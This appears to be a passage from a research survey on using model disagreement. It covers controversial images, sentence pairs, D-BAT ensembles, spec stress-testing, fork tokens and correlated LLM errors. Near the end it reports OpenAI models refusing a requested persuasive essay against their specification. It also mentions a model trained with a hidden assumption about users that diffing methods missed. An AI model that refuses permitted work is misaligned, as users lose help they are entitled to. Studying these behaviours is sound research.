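with an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. It tries 22 candidates at a time and keeps moving towards the better ones.

The search produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image by choosing between the two target classes. The four classifiers predicted these choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images that targeted them, about as often as guessing would. The majority vote of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no classifier was right more than 54.5% of the time.

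On every image, the two targeted classifiers prefer opposite answers and the person must choose one, so exactly one classifier predicts the person's choice. The average score of the four classifiers must therefore be 50%, however well or badly they resemble people. The informative result is that none of them stood out. According to the paper's simulations, a classifier would have scored about 86% if people's choices had followed its probabilities, and its opponents would have scored correspondingly lower.

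This restriction doesn't apply to networks that the search didn't target. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were more accurate under attack didn't agree with people more often. These results are better evidence of a general gap between networks and people, though the images may be unusually hard for these classifiers because the search selected images on which similar networks disagreed.

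Each of the four targeted classifiers also did much better on images made to separate the other three, scoring 64.6% to 72.0%. Much of their failure must therefore come from weaknesses specific to the network under attack. The study used only one trained copy of each classifier, so its results can't show whether a weakness came from the design or from that copy.

### Comparing distances instead of labels

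In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of every model. They used one copy to design the images and another to predict people's judgments, so a quirk of the first copy couldn't count against the model.

The study compared the representational geometries of six neural networks. A network turns each face into a list of internal activations, and its representational geometry is the pattern of distances between these lists. Two networks can give every face the same label and still differ in which faces they represent as similar. The six networks shared one architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as identifying people, redrawing the image, or recovering the shape, pose and lighting of a computer-generated head. The researchers searched for pairs of faces whose similarity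 the networks would rank differently. They then asked 864 people to arrange the pairs, six at a time, from most to least alike.

The six networks predicted people's rankings about equally well on randomly chosen, computer-generated faces seen from the front, but four clearly outperformed the other two on controversial pairs. The search was less necessary for photorealistic faces, because a network trained to identify people from photographs outperformed the rest even on random pairs. No network was best on every type of face, and none reached the noise ceiling.

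*Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies the approach to models that predict the brain's responses to complex stimuli such as speech. These models also tend to make very similar predictions for natural stimuli.

### Maximum differentiation and pairs of sentences

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte trace their idea to maximum differentiation competition, a method Wang and Simoncelli published in 2008 for comparing models that give an image a single number, such as its perceived quality. Starting from one image, the method raises model A's number while holding B's fixed, then lowers A's while holding B's fixed, and repeats both steps with the roles reversed. If people see a clear difference in quality between two images that B rates equally, B is wrong.

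To keep B's output fixed, a search can remove from A's gradient the component along B's gradient. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the remainder is (0.5, −0.5). To a linear approximation, adding this remainder to the input raises A's output by 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged. A search for a controversial image instead pushes both models' outputs in opposite directions at once, and it works with many classes and far from any natural image.

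Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the older idea of holding one model steady to text, where every change is noticeable. They compared nine language models, from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2. For a given pair of models, they started from a natural eight-word sentence and replaced words to make it less probable under one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under the other. They then repeated this with the models' roles reversed, which gave two sentences that the models ranked in opposite orders. A hundred people then said which sentence of a pair they were more likely to come across.

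For example, BERT, one of the nine models, assigned "This is the week you have been dying" about 240 times the probability of "That is the narrative we have been sold". GPT-2 assigned the second sentence more than 500,000 times the probability of the first, and all ten people who saw the pair also preferred the second.

On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the nine models did not differ significantly. On the synthetic pairs, the three simplest models scored far below 50%. As with the ImageNet classifiers, exactly one of the two targeted models is right each time, so low scores for some models mean high scores for others. Here, though, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were well ahead of the other models.

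In another comparison, which has no built-in average, people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that one of nine models rated at least as probable. They tended to prefer the natural sentence, regardless of which model was used. GPT-2 performed best over the whole dataset, but it too was significantly below the noise ceiling when the analysis took people's confidence into account. The models had learned from different texts and in different ways, so the experiment can't show why GPT-2 did best.

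## Ensembles trained to disagree, and disagreement in language models

The searches described so far hold trained models fixed and change the input until the models disagree. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) instead kept a set of inputs fixed and trained a second model to disagree with the first on them, so that the two would rely on different features of the data. They also tried generating the inputs with an adversarial search, but this didn't work for images. Text inputs have no gradient to follow in the usual sense, so researchers have mostly generated or sampled many prompts and scored how much the answers differ.

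### Training a second model to disagree

Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the labels and to ignore the rest. Pagliardini and colleagues gave each MNIST digit its own colour, so that every 1 was pink and every 5 was orange. An ordinary network trained on these images learned the colours. It was 12.3% accurate on test digits with random colours, barely better than guessing.

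Their method, D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training), starts with such a network. It then trains a second one on the same labelled images and on unlabelled images from another distribution, such as digits in random colours. For one labelled image x and one unlabelled image x̃, the second network's loss is

L(h₂(x), y) + α · A(x̃)

A(x̃) = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

Here L is the usual cross-entropy, α sets the weight on disagreement, and p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for classes 0 and 1 on x̃. The sum in brackets is the chance that the networks' labels would differ if each network drew a label at random from its own probabilities.

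Suppose the first network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 on the unlabelled image and the second gives it 0.8. The sum is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so A is 1.35. If training lowers the second network's probability to 0.1, the sum rises to 0.82 and A falls to 0.20. With α = 0.1 and a cross-entropy of 0.05 on the labelled image, the total loss falls from 0.19 to 0.07. If the first network's probability were 0.5, the sum would be 0.5 whatever the second network's probability was, so the term only has an effect where the first network's probability differs from 0.5.

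A simplified case, with colour and shape each coded as 0 or 1, shows why this can lead the second network to use shape. In the training images both features match the label, and in the unlabelled images they conflict. The first network uses colour, so it predicts 1 when the colour is 1 and the shape is 0. The second network has to predict 0 there, and 1 when the colour is 0 and the shape is 1. Shape gives these predictions and also fits the training labels. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds this solution in the simplified case. The proof requires unlabelled images that combine the features in new ways.

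### How well it works

The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and for D-BAT. In the last column, the unlabelled images came from neither the training nor the test distribution.

| Data | Unlabelled images from the test distribution | Unlabelled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
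| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | not given |
| Office-Home | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

In the joined images, both halves predict the label during training, but only the clothing or vehicle does in the test images. Waterbirds has a weaker shortcut, since the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in several styles, and Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from different hospitals that a network must check for cancer.

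D-BAT helped most where a shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly, and hardly at all on Office-Home. The researchers used labelled validation images to pick the better of two networks, and each figure is for that network. Except on Camelyon17, the validation images came from the same kind of data as the test images. D-BAT doesn't indicate which network to trust, so a user without such labels would be left with two conflicting answers.

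Averaging the networks' outputs is useful even without those labels, because the ensemble is less confident when its networks disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on images from CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's top probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate on the training classes, at 91.2% against 92%.

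### The choice of unlabelled data

The second network can disagree as required and still rely on colour if it learns to recognise the unlabelled images and changes its answers only on those. Pagliardini and colleagues found that larger networks did this more easily and needed a smaller α. Their experiments used values from 1 down to 0.000001.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT works best when the shortcut gives the wrong answer on every unlabelled input. If the shortcut is right half the time, the correct rule agrees with the first network on half the inputs, and D-BAT penalises that agreement. They proved that, in a simple two-dimensional task, the second model then inverts the first. DivDis, a rival method that makes the two models' answers statistically independent, does best on such balanced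 data. On images of digits joined to vehicles, both methods lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the data differed from the conditions that suited them best.

Deep networks don't always end up inverted, though. When the unlabelled images of digits joined to clothing came from the test distribution, they were balanced in this way, and D-BAT still reached 94.8% accuracy. But Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best network design or pretraining method could lower accuracy by 20 points, and that training more than two models didn't meaningfully improve the results.

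The loss may be part of the problem. The aim is to maximise the number of inputs on which the labels differ, but training has to use a smooth substitute for that number. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that for two closely related losses, a model can optimise the substitute perfectly and still fail to maximise the number. They note that D-BAT's loss also has no guarantee against this. Their own loss has that guarantee, and training with it produced more disagreement than the earlier losses did in almost 80% of their tests.

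### Why a nearby disagreement says little

D-BAT would be easier to use if it could make its own unlabelled inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this by starting from a training input x and searching for the change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises A(x + δ). The search is PGD with a different objective. The method worked on a toy problem with two input values, where the second model learned a more complex boundary than the first.

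They report that it doesn't work for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images, because a small change that makes the networks disagree is nearly always easy to find. They give no figures, but the explanation fits DIVA's high success rate at making networks disagree with their nearly identical 8-bit copies.

If a small change to nearly any image can make two networks disagree, finding such a change is poor evidence that they rely on different features. Suppose a search succeeds on 98% of images when the networks rely on different features and on 95% when they don't. A success then multiplies the odds that they rely on different features by only 1.03. A failure multiplies those odds by 0.4, so it is more informative, provided the search was sound and gradient masking didn't cause the failure. The size of the change needed can also be informative, as it is with minimum-distance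 attacks.

Such inputs make poor training material for the same reason. The second network can learn to react to the faint added pattern and keep using colour for everything else. Worse, a small change normally doesn't change the right answer, so wherever the first network still gives that answer, D-BAT would train the second to give a wrong one.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images and trains several output layers of one network to agree on the sharp images and differ on the blurred ones. This requires neither an outside dataset nor an adversarial search.

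### Scoring disagreement about text

A sentence is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker can't move it a small distance along a gradient. Counting changed words is a poor substitute for a norm, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning while replacing every word. The search for controversial sentence pairs handled discrete tokens by swapping words and comparing probabilities. Researchers who compare whole answers usually start with a large pool of prompts instead.

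In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that would expose faults in a model specification, a developer's document on how its models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that a language model had expressed in real conversations. Three language models wrote requests that made the two values in each pair conflict, along with versions that favoured one of them. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph assuring the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests, of which they judged about 300,000 sufficiently distinct.

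Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and rated all twelve answers. The disagreement score is

D = the larger of the two standard deviations of the ratings, one for each value

and the threshold for high disagreement is 1.5. If six models rate 5 on a value and six rate 2, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. A single dissenter reaches the threshold only from the opposite end of the scale, with eleven ratings of 0 and one of 6, for example. The score therefore favours requests that split the models into camps.

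At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960 requests with high disagreement among all twelve models. These counts don't measure how often the models would disagree in ordinary use, because the requests were written to provoke conflict.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, using the one that OpenAI publishes. Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it, and the researchers flagged an answer if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row in the table covers 1,000 requests.

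| Requests | No model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

A more varied set of answers is more likely to include a bad one, which partly explains the drop in the middle column. But such a set should also be more likely to include a good one, so the rise in the last column is better evidence of a fault in the specification. In some of these cases, the specification's rules conflict. Answering a risky question breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

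Finding one such case would take reading about 20 requests from the last row, compared with about 90 chosen at random. The judges are a weak point, because any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Zhang and colleagues traced most of these disagreements to different readings of the specification, which may itself be a sign of unclear wording.

### Fork tokens

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for disagreement one token at a time. They wanted to know how two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed, and used prompts from real conversations with chatbots. One version wrote a response, and both versions then gave their probabilities for the next token at each position in it. The score for a position is

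KL / (H₁ + H₂)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The entropies H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If one model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the score is about 40. If the first model gives them 0.7 and 0.3 and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the score is about 0.28. Like the score for controversial images, this score is high when the models disagree confidently.

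The researchers let each model continue the text 20 times at the highest-scoring positions, which they call fork tokens. The continuations differed mostly in formatting. In one case, one version always opened a formula with two dollar signs, while the other always used a single dollar sign. In another, one version wrote headings where the other used bold type.

Dividing by entropy probably contributed to this. A model's formatting habits can be almost fixed, so its entropy at those points is very low. A difference in judgement or tone can appear in many different wordings, so it may never score highly at any single token. Comparing whole responses gave somewhat broader descriptions, for example that the newer version organises information in tables. The share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

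A sample of ordinary prompts can also miss a difference. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods that compare whole responses on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this from 1,000 ordinary prompts, of which only 57 were well suited to revealing it. Even on a further 513 suitable prompts, the trained model didn't make the assumption significantly more often than the original. The difference was clear on questions chosen to reveal it, such as what to wear to a wedding.

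### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, discovered a use for disagreement by accident while using language models to translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They tried a second model because of cost, and it disagreed with the first on one piece of code, which exposed a wrong translation that had passed their checks. They argue that disagreement is strong evidence that an output is worth checking, but that agreement is only weak evidence of correctness because models share training data and default behaviors.

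The second half of this argument has good support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they guessed at random. The models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

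Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 99.6% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 7% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, a shared answer is right only 93.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than one model alone. The models then disagree on about 7% of questions, and checking only those would reveal just 39% of the first model's mistakes.

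Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right for some pairs than for others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In the example above, this share is 0.47. Across four real pairs tested on hard science questions, it ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. At 0.021, two models that were each 90% accurate would be right more than 99% of the time when they agreed. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) also found that agreement is some evidence of correctness. Among 34 models answering radiology questions, correct majorities were larger than incorrect ones, though some large majorities were wrong. Amir and colleagues successfully used agreement to select controllers.

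The claim about disagreement is safest when a question has one right answer. Grynets and colleagues acknowledge that two different translations can both be valid, and most of the fork tokens reflected harmless differences in style. How the input was found also matters. Users may well encounter a disagreement that occurs on an ordinary prompt, whereas a strong search on images can produce one almost anywhere.

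Like differential testing, comparing language models' answers misses faults that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as a breach of the specification, which tells models to present any point of view on request, but the models' disagreement score was low.

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) therefore uses disagreement between two models only to build a queue for review, and doesn't treat agreement as a reason to close a case. Cases with medical or legal consequences still go to a specialist, who checks them against official sources. Grynets and colleagues could check their system's output more directly, by running the original code on a real Oracle database and comparing the results. Of 114 translations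 that their system had accepted, 25 were wrong or impossible to verify.
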